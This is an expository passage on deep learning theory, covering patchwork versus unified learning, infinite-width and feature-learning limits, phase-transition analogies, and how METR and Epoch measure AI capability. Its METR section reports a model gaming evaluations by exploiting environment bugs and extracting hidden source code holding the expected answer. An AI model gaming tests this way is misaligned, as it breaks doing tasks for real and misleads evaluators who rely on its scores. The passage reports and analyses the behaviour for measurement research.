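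In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn (2026) expects large models to look less tidy than the small network. He argues that networks usually learn patchworks of separate pieces, which each handle some of the inputs and share no general rule. He gives three reasons. Many of the solutions that fit the training data are patchworks. Training makes small adjustments, which tend to find such local solutions first. Once a patchwork predicts well enough, the training objective puts little pressure on the network to replace it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a similar hypothesis, with the example that networks split knowledge of how to add numbers into disconnected, redundant pieces.

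On this view, modular addition is an exception, mainly because weight decay kept pushing the network towards a simpler solution and the task had a simple rule to find. Freeborn contrasts it with a 2025 study in which Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", including neurons that respond when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. Their finding agrees with the evidence that Gemma-2-2b had not learned general rules for addition.

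The argument is plausible, but the presence of weight decay alone can't explain the difference. Gromov's networks grokked without it, and developers commonly use it when training language models too. Freeborn's more careful claim is that language models face no pressure specific to arithmetic. Sums are a tiny part of their training data, and a slightly clumsy way of adding barely affects their overall performance. That seems right, though it is hard to test without a way to measure the pressure on a particular skill.

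The difference between a rule and a patchwork is also a matter of degree. Haiku's table of last digits needs at most 100 entries, one for each ordered pair of digits, and each entry is used in 100 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The table is less elegant than a rotation but far more compact than a memorised list of every sum. The small network is not perfectly unified either, since it runs five versions of the same calculation side by side, much as a larger model can contain many overlapping circuits for copying.

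Freeborn thinks that size alone won't fix fragmentation, because "a larger patchwork is still a patchwork". In *Emergence is Overrated*, a reply to Krakauer and colleagues, Kilov (2026) doubts that fragmentation needs fixing, arguing that human expertise is mostly a patchwork too. Chess experts remember real positions far better than beginners do, but lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Experienced surgeons do no better on a simulator than less experienced ones unless they have used that simulator before.

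If Kilov is right, a patchwork ability is as real as any other, but we can't trust a description of it as far. Someone who knows that a network adds by rotation can infer from a sample of sums that it will get the others right. If the network uses a patchwork instead, success on one range of numbers is weak evidence about another, so a tester has to check each range separately.

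## Infinitely wide networks and the use of limits

Nanda and colleagues could derive modular addition in detail because their network was tiny. Most networks have too many parts for that, so theorists often study the limit a network approaches as its size grows without bound, where the mathematics can be simpler. Physicists have long treated gases and magnets the same way. Physicists and philosophers of physics disagree about what to conclude when a behaviour appears in exact form only in the infinite limit.

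### Phase transitions in finite matter

A magnet abruptly loses its magnetism when it gets hot enough, which is an example of a phase transition. Statistical mechanics, which derives the properties of matter from its particles, starts from a sum with one term for each arrangement of the particles. In a simple model magnet, each of N atoms points up or down, so the sum has 2^N terms. Every term varies smoothly with temperature, and so does any finite sum of them. The results can therefore have jumps or kinks only if N is infinite.

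The physicist Leo Kadanoff wrote that phase transitions "only occur in systems with an infinite number of degrees of freedom". Real magnets have finitely many atoms, and the philosopher Robert Batterman, among others, has inferred that phase transitions cannot be reduced to the behaviour of finite collections of atoms. Norton, in *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence in the Physics of Phase Transitions*, calls Kadanoff's remark dangerous if taken literally, because melting ice would then refute the atomic theory of matter.

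Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, accepts the mathematics but disputes the inference. He argues that physicists can deduce the abrupt change if they take the limit first. Someone who allows only finite N in the lower-level theory can't make this deduction, so part of the dispute is about what that theory includes. He also argues that a weaker version of the behaviour, still novel and robust, already appears at finite N, and that only this version is physically real. In a magnet with 10²³ atoms, the change is so steep that no thermometer could distinguish it from a jump.

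He also rejects the proposal to define emergence by singular limits, in which, roughly, the behaviour at the limit differs sharply from the behaviour on the way to it. Two of his four examples involve no such difference. In one of them, Poincaré's roulette wheel, the chance of red approaches one half as the red and black sectors become narrower and more numerous, almost regardless of how the croupier spins the wheel. Nobody can make sectors narrower than an atom, but the chances of red and black are nearly equal long before the sectors are that narrow.

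Norton agrees with Butterfield and adds that the two camps are comparing different levels. Philosophers usually ask whether thermodynamics, which describes bulk quantities such as temperature and pressure, reduces to the statistical mechanics of all the particles together. Norton says it does, if a close approximation counts. For example, a fall in the entropy of a closed system is impossible in thermodynamics but only extremely improbable in statistical mechanics. Physicists who work on solids and liquids more often compare many particles with a few, and Norton finds emergence in that comparison. A method that tracks a few particles and replaces the rest with their average effect fails near a phase transition, where departures from the average matter most. Some properties do scale up from a few particles to many, such as the pressure of an ideal gas, which is the average pressure from one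 molecule times the number of molecules.

### A majority vote

Suppose N voters answer a yes-or-no question, with N odd. Each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

M(N, p) = Σ C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N−k), summed over every k greater than N/2,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of N.

| Number of voters | 11 | 101 | 1,001 | Limit |
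|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right when p = 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Majority right when p = 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Values of p between which M rises from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.32 and 0.68 | 0.44 and 0.56 | 0.48 and 0.52 | jumps at 0.5 |

For any finite N, M is a polynomial in p, so its graph is a smooth curve. As N grows, the share of right answers approaches p. In the limit, the majority is therefore right with probability 1 if p is above 0.5 and with probability 0 if p is below it. We have thus deduced the step, although the curve becomes a true step only in the limit. The last row shows that the curve steepens well before then, and a committee of 1,001 people is already more reliable than any of its members when p is between 0.5 and 1.

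The deduction depends on how the votes are related as well as on what each voter does. If all the voters copy one newspaper that is right with probability 0.55, the majority is also right with probability 0.55, however many voters there are. Independent voters are an easier case than the atoms in a magnet, which influence their neighbours.

The limit can also mislead. At p = 0.51, a majority of 1,001 is right only 74 per cent of the time, and for any N, the limit is badly wrong when p is close enough to 0.5. The order of the limits matters too. If N goes to infinity before p falls towards 0.5, the majority's chance of being right stays at 1, but if p goes to 0.5 first, the chance is 0.5 for every N.

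### The limit in which features stay fixed

A neural network also adds up many small contributions. The width of a layer is its number of units, n, and each unit in the next layer receives a weighted sum of their n activations. The weights are random before training, and engineers usually give them a typical size proportional to 1/√n, because n independent contributions of that size add up to about 1, whatever n is.

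In 1996 Radford Neal described how the outputs of a network with one hidden layer behave as the layer's width goes to infinity. By the central limit theorem, they follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the random choice of weights. Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, explains how much this simplifies the network. Describing how its outputs on ten inputs vary together could require about a thousand numbers, one for every group of inputs. A Gaussian centred on zero requires 55, one for each input and one for each pair.

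Later researchers, including Jacot and colleagues in 2018, followed such networks through training. They found that the weights and hidden activations barely change, even though the output changes a great deal. A stripped-down network shows how this can happen. Unit i multiplies the input x by a weight wᵢ, and the network adds up the results with fixed signs aᵢ, each +1 or −1, and a scale factor s:

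output = s × (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + ... + aₙwₙ) × x

Suppose x = 1 and training has to raise the output by 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, so here it moves every wᵢ by the same distance δ, in the direction of its sign. These changes raise the output by s × n × δ in total, so δ = 1/(s × n). The table compares the usual scale factor with a smaller one, for weights that start at a typical size of 1.

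| | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1/√n: typical output before training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s = 1/√n: movement of each weight | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| s = 1/n: typical output before training | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| s = 1/n: movement of each weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the usual factor, a million tiny weight changes are enough to change the output by 1. In the infinite-width limit, the individual weights and hidden activations don't change. Real networks have non-linear units and also train their output weights, but the same counting applies.

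Because the weights stay so close to their starting values, a straight-line approximation of the network remains accurate throughout training. With squared error and small steps of size η, each step changes the output f(x) on any input x by

−η × Σ K(x, xⱼ) × (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ), summed over the training inputs xⱼ with correct outputs yⱼ.

K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a training step on one input affects the output on another. In the infinite-width limit, K keeps its initial value throughout training, so theorists can calculate the trained network's predictions without training it. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report that such calculations accurately predict the error of linearised networks on new data and help to explain why networks tend to learn simple functions. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning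 a language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, is close to training with a fixed K.

The limit leaves out feature learning, in which a network develops internal representations from its data. In Roberts's example of recognising a cat, the early layers of an image network can learn to detect edges, which later layers combine into fur, whiskers and faces. In the infinite-width limit, the hidden layers' representation of an image does not depend on the training data. According to Simon and colleagues, theories based on this limit often overestimate how much data a network needs. Researchers now call training without feature learning "lazy" and training with it "rich".

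The circles in the modular addition networks and the attention patterns behind copying both formed during training, so neither could develop in the lazy limit. Someone who knew only this limit might conclude that such structures are irreducible, because the best available mathematical theory would leave them out. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes an account of grokking in which the kernel stays nearly fixed while the network memorises, and the features change only later. On this account, the lazy limit describes the memorising but not the discovery of the rule.

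### Corrections for finite width

We can recover what the limit leaves out by calculating how a finite network differs from it. Coin tosses illustrate the idea. If we toss n fair coins, count each head as +1 and each tail as −1, and divide the sum by √n, the result is nearly Gaussian for large n. The average of its fourth power is exactly 3 − 2/n, compared with 3 for the Gaussian. That gives 2.8 for ten coins and 2.98 for a hundred. The Gaussian is the first approximation, and the term in 1/n corrects it.

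*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), which Roberts wrote with Sho Yaida based on research with Boris Hanin, applies this method to neural networks. With the first correction included, a network's outputs are only nearly Gaussian. The kernel also changes during training, so the network learns features to some extent. The corrections accumulate across layers, and their size depends on the depth divided by the width. This ratio is 0.01 for ten layers of 1,000 units and 0.1 for a hundred layers of the same width. The expansion is useful as long as the ratio is small.

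Feature learning reverses the relation that Batterman and Butterfield were arguing about. A magnet's transition is sharpest in the infinite limit and slightly blurred in real magnets, whereas a finite network can learn features and its lazy limit can't. Taking a system to its infinite limit may therefore remove a property that every finite version has, as well as add one that they all lack.

### A limit in which features are learned

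A different scale factor keeps feature learning in the limit. In the last two rows of the table, s is 1/n, and every weight has to move by 1 at any width to produce the same change in output. Training steps have to be larger because each weight now has less effect on the error. The output starts at zero in the limit, but each training step can still change it by a normal amount.

Several groups studied this limit in 2018 for networks with one hidden layer. Geiger and colleagues in 2020, and Greg Yang and Edward Hu in 2021, extended it to networks of any depth. The resulting recipe for scaling the starting weights and the training steps is called the Maximal Update Parameterization. In this limit hidden units can specialise and representations adapt to the data, so infinite width does not by itself prevent a network from learning features.

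The same contrast appears in finite networks. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues (2019) in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its hidden weights grew and lined up with the three directions that the smaller network used. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved. The loss fell in both cases, so it alone would not have revealed that changing the multiplier had changed how the network learned.

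Depth raises a similar choice. In a transformer, each layer adds to the residual stream, so theorists have to shrink the additions as they add layers. Shrinking them in proportion to 1/depth makes the stream change smoothly from layer to layer, while shrinking them in proportion to 1/√depth makes it change like a random walk. Transformers built in these two ways reach qualitatively different solutions, and Simon and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which limit is more important.

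The order of limits also matters for training time and weight decay. If weight decay is extremely weak but training goes on forever, a network first minimises its loss and then shrinks its weights while keeping the loss minimal. The modular addition networks went through similar stages. If weight decay is exactly zero, the penalty that drives the second stage is missing, however long training lasts.

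So a claim that an ability "appears in the limit" is incomplete until someone specifies what grows, what stays fixed and how everything else changes with that growth.

### Defining emergent intelligence as a limit

Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, make the limit part of the definition of emergence in foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. They treat performance as a function of excess risk, the gap between the model's expected loss and the lowest achievable loss. Performance depends on the amount of training data N, the number of parameters P and the number of training steps K. If performance approaches a limit as N, P and K go to infinity, they say the model displays emergent intelligence, and they define that intelligence as the limiting performance.

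This definition is far too broad, because it doesn't require a larger model to do anything that a smaller one couldn't. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions at every size qualifies, since its accuracy has a limit of 25 per cent. Any loss that never rises with scale and can't fall below zero must also approach a limit.

The theory also assumes that the order of the limits doesn't matter, but it can matter in simple cases. In ordinary least-squares regression on noisy data, the error on new data can grow without bound if the number of parameters and the number of examples rise together and stay nearly equal, but it shrinks to the noise level if the examples far outnumber the parameters.

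Most of the mathematics concerns depth. Shu and colleagues keep the width finite and treat a network as a stack of blocks T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. If the output settles down as the stack grows, they call the infinite stack the limit architecture. Their main tool is the Lip number of a block,

Lip(T) = limit of L(Tᵐ)^(1/m) as m goes to infinity,

where Tᵐ means applying T m times, and L is the largest factor by which a map stretches the distance between two inputs. Their theorem states that the limit architecture exists if and only if two conditions hold. From some layer onwards every block has a Lip number of at most 1, and the blocks approach a single map quickly enough for their remaining differences to have a finite sum. The theorem also assumes that whenever a block changes a state, it moves it closer to every point that the block leaves fixed.

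The argument depends heavily on that further assumption. Suppose one block turns the pair (x, y) into (2y, 0) and another turns it into (0, 2x). Applying either block twice gives (0, 0), so both have a Lip number of 0. But alternating them multiplies one of the numbers by 4 every two layers, so it grows without bound. The Lip number describes what happens when a network repeats one block, but real networks stack different ones. The assumption about fixed points rules this example out, because each block can move a state farther from (0, 0).

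To prove that performance has a limit, Shu and colleagues also assume that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. The argument about gradient descent requires the loss to be convex in the weights, which it isn't for deep networks. It is convex for lazy networks trained on squared error, but those networks don't learn features.

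With stronger assumptions, the team derives a bound on the distance from the limit, up to a constant and with high probability:

N^(−1/2) + P^(−1/2) + βᴷ, with β less than 1.

Shu and colleagues describe this as consistent with the measured scaling of language models. The form is similar, but the exponents differ. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated that the part of the loss due to limited model size falls roughly as P^(−0.34). With a hundred times as many parameters, that part falls to about a fifth, while the bound would fall to a tenth. Either the bound's assumptions fail for those models or its constants are too large for it to be informative at their sizes.

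### Tests on GPT-style models

Shu and colleagues apply their theory to two designs that differ in the position of layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations. GPT-1 normalises after adding each block's output to the residual stream, while GPT-2 normalises the input to each block. According to the theory, GPT-1-like models have an infinite Lip number and no limit architecture. GPT-2-like models have a limit architecture, provided that the parts of each block are dissipative, which roughly means that they pull states together. Whether they are dissipative depends on the weights as well as the design.

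The team trained one model of each kind, each with 1 billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens of text. Across 13 benchmarks, the GPT-2-like model averaged 47.6 per cent and the GPT-1-like model 34.9 per cent. On LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage, they scored 29.8 and 0 per cent. The GPT-1-like model seems to have learned very little. It scored higher only on a test of whether two questions are duplicates, by 63.2 per cent to 43.1, and a model that always answered no would also score 63.2 per cent.

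In further runs with 6 to 96 layers, the training loss of GPT-1-like models fell at first, then jumped and stayed high, and the problem became worse with depth. This is good evidence that the position of the normalisation affects whether deep models train stably. But OpenAI successfully trained the original GPT-1 in 2018 with 12 layers of the design that supposedly has no limit, so a finite model can work without one. The experiments also don't test for emergence with scale, because they don't check whether larger models gain an ability that smaller ones lack.

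Researchers ran a separate test of the condition that later blocks approach a single map, using five open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They fed the activations from one layer into every layer separately and compared each output with the input. Most later layers changed activations from deeper layers very little, which the researchers interpret as convergence.

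That interpretation is doubtful. Each layer adds a small update to a large residual stream, so its output resembles its input even when the update matters. If the stream has length 100 and a layer adds a perpendicular update of length 5, the cosine similarity between input and output is still 0.999. Forty such updates in the same direction would add up to a length of 200. The researchers also measured distance and report that it fell close to zero, which is stronger evidence. But they found that the last few layers behave differently, and a test on 80 layers can't establish whether an infinite sum is finite.

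### Comparing the margin with the error

*From Approximation to Emergence* gives a more useful definition. It starts with a sequence of models, a set of questions and a way of scoring the answers. A score is a candidate for emergence if its curve is smooth for every finite model but changes sharply in the limit, as the majority vote does. The monograph treats such a change as a reason to look for a new mechanism, but not as proof of one.

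It then asks when a finite model will inherit an ability from the limit. Let Δ, the margin, be the limiting model's score on a set of questions minus the pass mark. A finite model has the ability whenever

optimisation error + architecture error + sample error < Δ.

These errors come from imperfect training, limited model size and limited data.

Suppose we call a majority reliable if it is right at least 90 per cent of the time. For any p above 0.5 the limiting score is 1, so the margin is 0.1. The error falls below this margin with about 160 voters at p = 0.55, but it takes about 4,100 at p = 0.51, roughly 25 times as many, even though the limit and the margin are the same. We therefore can't work out the size at which an ability appears from the limit alone. We also need to know how quickly finite systems approach it.

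The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The monograph gives a formula for the three errors but describes its constants as schematic, and it doesn't test the criterion on real models. One of the two alternative bounds on the architecture error is proportional to Lip(T)^P. That bound doesn't shrink if Lip(T) is exactly 1, the case Shu and colleagues consider essential for emergent intelligence. Applying the criterion to a language model would also require the score of an infinite model. Nobody can measure that score, so a researcher would face the forecasting problem again when extrapolating it from finite models.

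A more practical proposal in the monograph is finite-size scaling, a method from physics. Near a transition, curves for systems of different sizes often turn out to be the same curve, stretched by different amounts. For the vote,

M(N, p) ≈ Φ(2 × (p − 0.5) × √N),

where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian curve. The majority's chance depends almost entirely on the product of (p − 0.5) and √N, so 101 voters with p = 0.55 and 1,001 voters with p = 0.516 are both right about 84 per cent of the time. Someone who had measured the curve for the smaller group could predict it for the larger one. If an ability in language models followed such a law, small models would show roughly where the change will come and how steep it will be. Researchers would need many training runs at each size to find out, as in the addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues. Whether anyone can prove such laws for realistic attention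 models is an open problem.

Mathematicians have solved some simpler cases, including one in which a simplified form of attention learns to do linear regression from examples in the prompt. In the limit they use, the number of input dimensions, the length of the prompt and the number of different training tasks grow in fixed proportion, while the amount of training data grows as the square of the number of dimensions. The model memorises the tasks it has seen when there are few of them relative to the dimensions, and learns to solve new ones from the prompt when there are many. If the number of tasks stayed fixed while everything else grew, the ratio of tasks to dimensions would fall to zero and the theory would cover only memorisation.

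### Where limits help

Simon and colleagues argue that limits are a main reason to expect a scientific theory of deep learning. Nobody can follow hundreds of billions of weights individually. Physicists had a similar problem with the particles in a gas, and the ideal gas law, which they derived for infinitely many particles, describes a real container of gas well. Simon and colleagues want a theory of learning that makes quantitative predictions simple, repeatable experiments can check, with a clear account of where it stops working. By that standard, a limit is useful if it predicts something about finite networks.

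The feature-learning limit already has a practical use of this kind. Choosing a good size for the training steps normally takes many trial runs, which are too expensive for the largest models. Under the scaling in the last two rows of the table, each weight must move by the same amount at every width to produce a given change in output. Settings that work in a narrow network should therefore work in a wide one, so engineers can tune a small model and use the same settings for a large one. With the usual scaling, the required movement changes with width, so the best settings may change too.

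These predictions concern averages and other coarse quantities, such as the loss on new data. Simon and colleagues say that the emerging theory favours accurate predictions of the average case over guarantees about the worst case. An excellent approximation to the average can still be useless for predicting rare failures. With 1,001 voters and p = 0.55, the limit gives the majority's success rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, but it also implies that the majority is never wrong, when it is wrong about 7 times in 10,000.

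## One score for many tasks

People who compare language models also rely on averages, in their case over tasks. One number may sum up a model's results on a hundred programming problems or dozens of exams. When the number goes up, the model may have become more capable in general, or only better at tasks like those in the set.

### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known number of this kind, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

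1. METR pays professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a program can mark. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.
2. An AI agent, meaning a model connected to software that lets it run commands and use tools, attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times.
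3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, this is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time.

The curve can be written as

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks and not how long the agent works, which is usually several times less than a person would need.

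*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It measured a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. A steady trend like this lets people forecast the horizons of models that haven't been built yet.

On the original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, which METR's David Rein discusses in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026). Its 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes. A curve through those two points has β of about 0.58. It gives the model a 40 per cent chance of completing a ten-hour task and would put the 99 per cent horizon at about seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99 per cent horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken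 tasks could change the result greatly.

The curve also hides differences between tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which task the agent faces can therefore often predict its success much better than someone who knows only the task's length.

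This matters when a task can be attempted more than once. Suppose one model always solves half the tasks of a certain length and never solves the rest, while a second model has an even chance of solving each one. Both have the same 50 per cent horizon, but after ten independent attempts at every task, the first model has still solved only half of them and the second has solved 99.9 per cent.

### One model, several horizons

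In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a changed set of tasks. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320, though the model was the same. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake in its fitting, which changed the values again. These changes were small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, and most of the January values lay within the old confidence intervals.

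Other choices matter far more. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tested it and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon then depended on how METR counted those attempts:

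| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which are needed to estimate a long horizon precisely.

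Whether to count cheating as failure depends on what we want to know. Someone who hands work to the agent and needs it done properly should count it as failure. But a model that cheated on a task might have solved it honestly if no shortcut had been available, so the attempt is weak evidence of its capability (what it can do when it tries) and better evidence of its propensity (what it tends to do). METR adds that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. A score read as a measure of ability therefore depends partly on the model's propensity to cheat and partly on the prompt.

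The horizon also depends on the conditions the model works under. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do when it has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. On 37 sets of questions, its 50 per cent horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. When it can write out its reasoning and use tools, the same model can reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The two figures come from different tasks, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the written reasoning. Still, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon has no definite value until someone specifies the tasks and the conditions.

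### Tasks that no program can mark

By May 2026, METR was warning that its task set gave unreliable values above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title also includes the words "are getting harder to measure". The working-week figure comes from press reports of this update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

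The update included tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on those. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

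METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already applied the method to other tasks, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons also grew exponentially on these tasks, but their lengths differed greatly, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic check scores it.

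Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what models can do on real research. His main evidence is OpenAI's data on work inside the company, where the length of task that its models complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. He attributes this to a selection effect, because a test that a program can mark can include only clear-cut tasks.

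The selection effect is real, and METR acknowledges it. The slow growth is harder to interpret, because employees choose what to give the models and may hand over vaguer or harder work as the models improve. That would hold down the measured horizon even if the models were getting better at every fixed task. But Naam's conclusion about forecasting still holds, because a company that wants to know how much work it can hand over needs to know how the models do on the tasks its employees will choose.

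### Placing models and tests on one scale

The time horizon uses one collection of tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines many separate benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed questions. Ho and colleagues describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope a. The predicted score is

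score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_b × (C_m − D_b))).

A computer looks for the values of C, D and a that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Models don't all need to take the same tests. If old models took only easy tests and new ones only hard tests, a few other models that took both are enough to connect the two groups.

The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. The predictions stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

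A more serious limitation is that the method assumes one number is enough to describe each model. Suppose that a programming benchmark and a history benchmark are equally difficult and equally steep. One model scores 73 per cent on programming and 27 per cent on history, and another scores the reverse. Both models get the same index, and the formula wrongly predicts 50 per cent in all four cases. The index is informative only to the extent that real models don't differ in this way.

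Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has the equal intervals of a thermometer, on which each extra degree is the same amount of heating. He thinks we can usually trust a benchmark to rank models, but not to show how much better one is than another.

Lewis's objection affects claims that people now make with these indices. In November 2026, METR used Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index to assess how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,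 so outsiders can check only part of the case for METR's conclusions.

Changing the zero or the unit of an index doesn't alter a ratio of growth rates, but rescaling the index nonlinearly can. If an index goes from 100 to 110 in one year and to 129 in the next, growth is 1.9 times as fast in the second year. Taking the logarithm of every score changes that ratio to 1.7, and squaring every score changes it to 2.2. All three versions rank the models identically and can predict the same benchmark results if we adjust the curves to match. The logistic curve is a reasonable choice and keeps the formula simple, but a claim of "two years of progress in one" depends partly on that choice.

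### Is there one factor behind the scores?

The index would have a firmer basis if a single underlying ability explained most of the differences between models. Kearns used methods from psychology to examine whether one does. He treats a capability as a construct, a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly. Psychologists treat traits such as openness to experience the same way and infer them from answers to many imperfect questions. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is meant to measure.

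Kearns checks whether scores on different tests of the same capability rise and fall together across models, and whether they do so more closely than scores on tests of different capabilities. If scores on mathematics tests correlate with history scores as strongly as they do with each other, we have no evidence of a separate mathematical capability, even if the models can solve equations.

Earlier studies that he reviews mostly found that models that did well on one test tended to do well on others. Burnell and colleagues (2023) compared 29 models and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tests. Ilić and Gignac (2024) tested 591 models and found an average correlation of 0.73, with a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. Ruan and colleagues (2024) studied 77 models and found that one dimension captured about 80 per cent of the variance.

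Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 multiple-choice tests from BIG-Bench Hard. The tests range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. He used factor analysis, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus an error specific to that test. On the raw scores, one factor explained 72 per cent of the variance that the factors captured, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it. Kearns concluded that this factor was a proxy for model size and that a "general ability" inferred from it was an illusion.

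He then proposed a model that includes size as an influence on the factors and transforms the scores so that differences near the top and near the level of guessing count for more. With no allowance for guessing, a rise from 90 to 95 per cent counts nearly four times as much as a rise from 50 to 55. In this model, the dominant factor split into three, which explained 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

Kearns attributes the change to the explicit treatment of size, but his results suggest that it came from transforming the scores. When he transformed the scores and left size out, the three largest factors explained 41, 37 and 14 per cent, almost exactly the same split as with size included. The dominance of one factor therefore depended on the measure, much like the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic.

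That doesn't rule out a general ability. Kearns's method allows the factors to correlate, so a general ability could reappear in those correlations. The three factors also rise at successively larger model sizes, as we would expect if they sorted the tests partly by difficulty and not only by kind. And size doesn't fully explain why scores move together. After Kearns removed the effect of size from each test, the average correlation between tests fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Some models still do better than others of the same size across a fairly wide range of tests, perhaps because their developers have better data or train for longer.

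In his second experiment, he left out one of the 19 tests and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He used the weaker 80 per cent of models to learn how those capabilities relate to scores on the missing test, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20 per cent. He repeated this for every test. The average squared error on the transformed scale was 1.16 for his method, 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' method, and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone.

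Both methods predicted the missing score better than model size did on all 19 tests, which is good evidence that the other scores contain information about it. The evidence that Kearns's method is the better one is weak. The difference between the methods wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.637), which the abstract doesn't include, and about 70 per cent of it came from a single test. Every question also came from one multiple-choice collection, which limits the conclusion. Kearns also warns that published models are not a random sample, since developers may release only those that do well.

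### An average with a shape that no task has

Factor analysis looks for something simpler behind a set of scores. Sometimes averaging itself produces the simplicity. Suppose a model has a probability of 0.1 of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance that it still hasn't solved the problem after k attempts is 0.9^k, which falls exponentially with k, as it would for any other fixed probability between 0 and 1.

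Now take a large set of problems whose success rates p differ, with density 0.5 × p^(−0.5) between 0 and 1. Under this density the share of problems with a success rate below x is √x. One problem in ten has a rate below 0.01, and one in a hundred has a rate below 0.0001. The average share that remains unsolved after k attempts is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k × 0.5 × p^(−0.5) dp ≈ 0.89/√k.

| Attempts | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
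|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved, one problem with p = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| Unsolved, average over the set | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.088 | 0.028 |
| 0.89/√k | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.089 | 0.028 |

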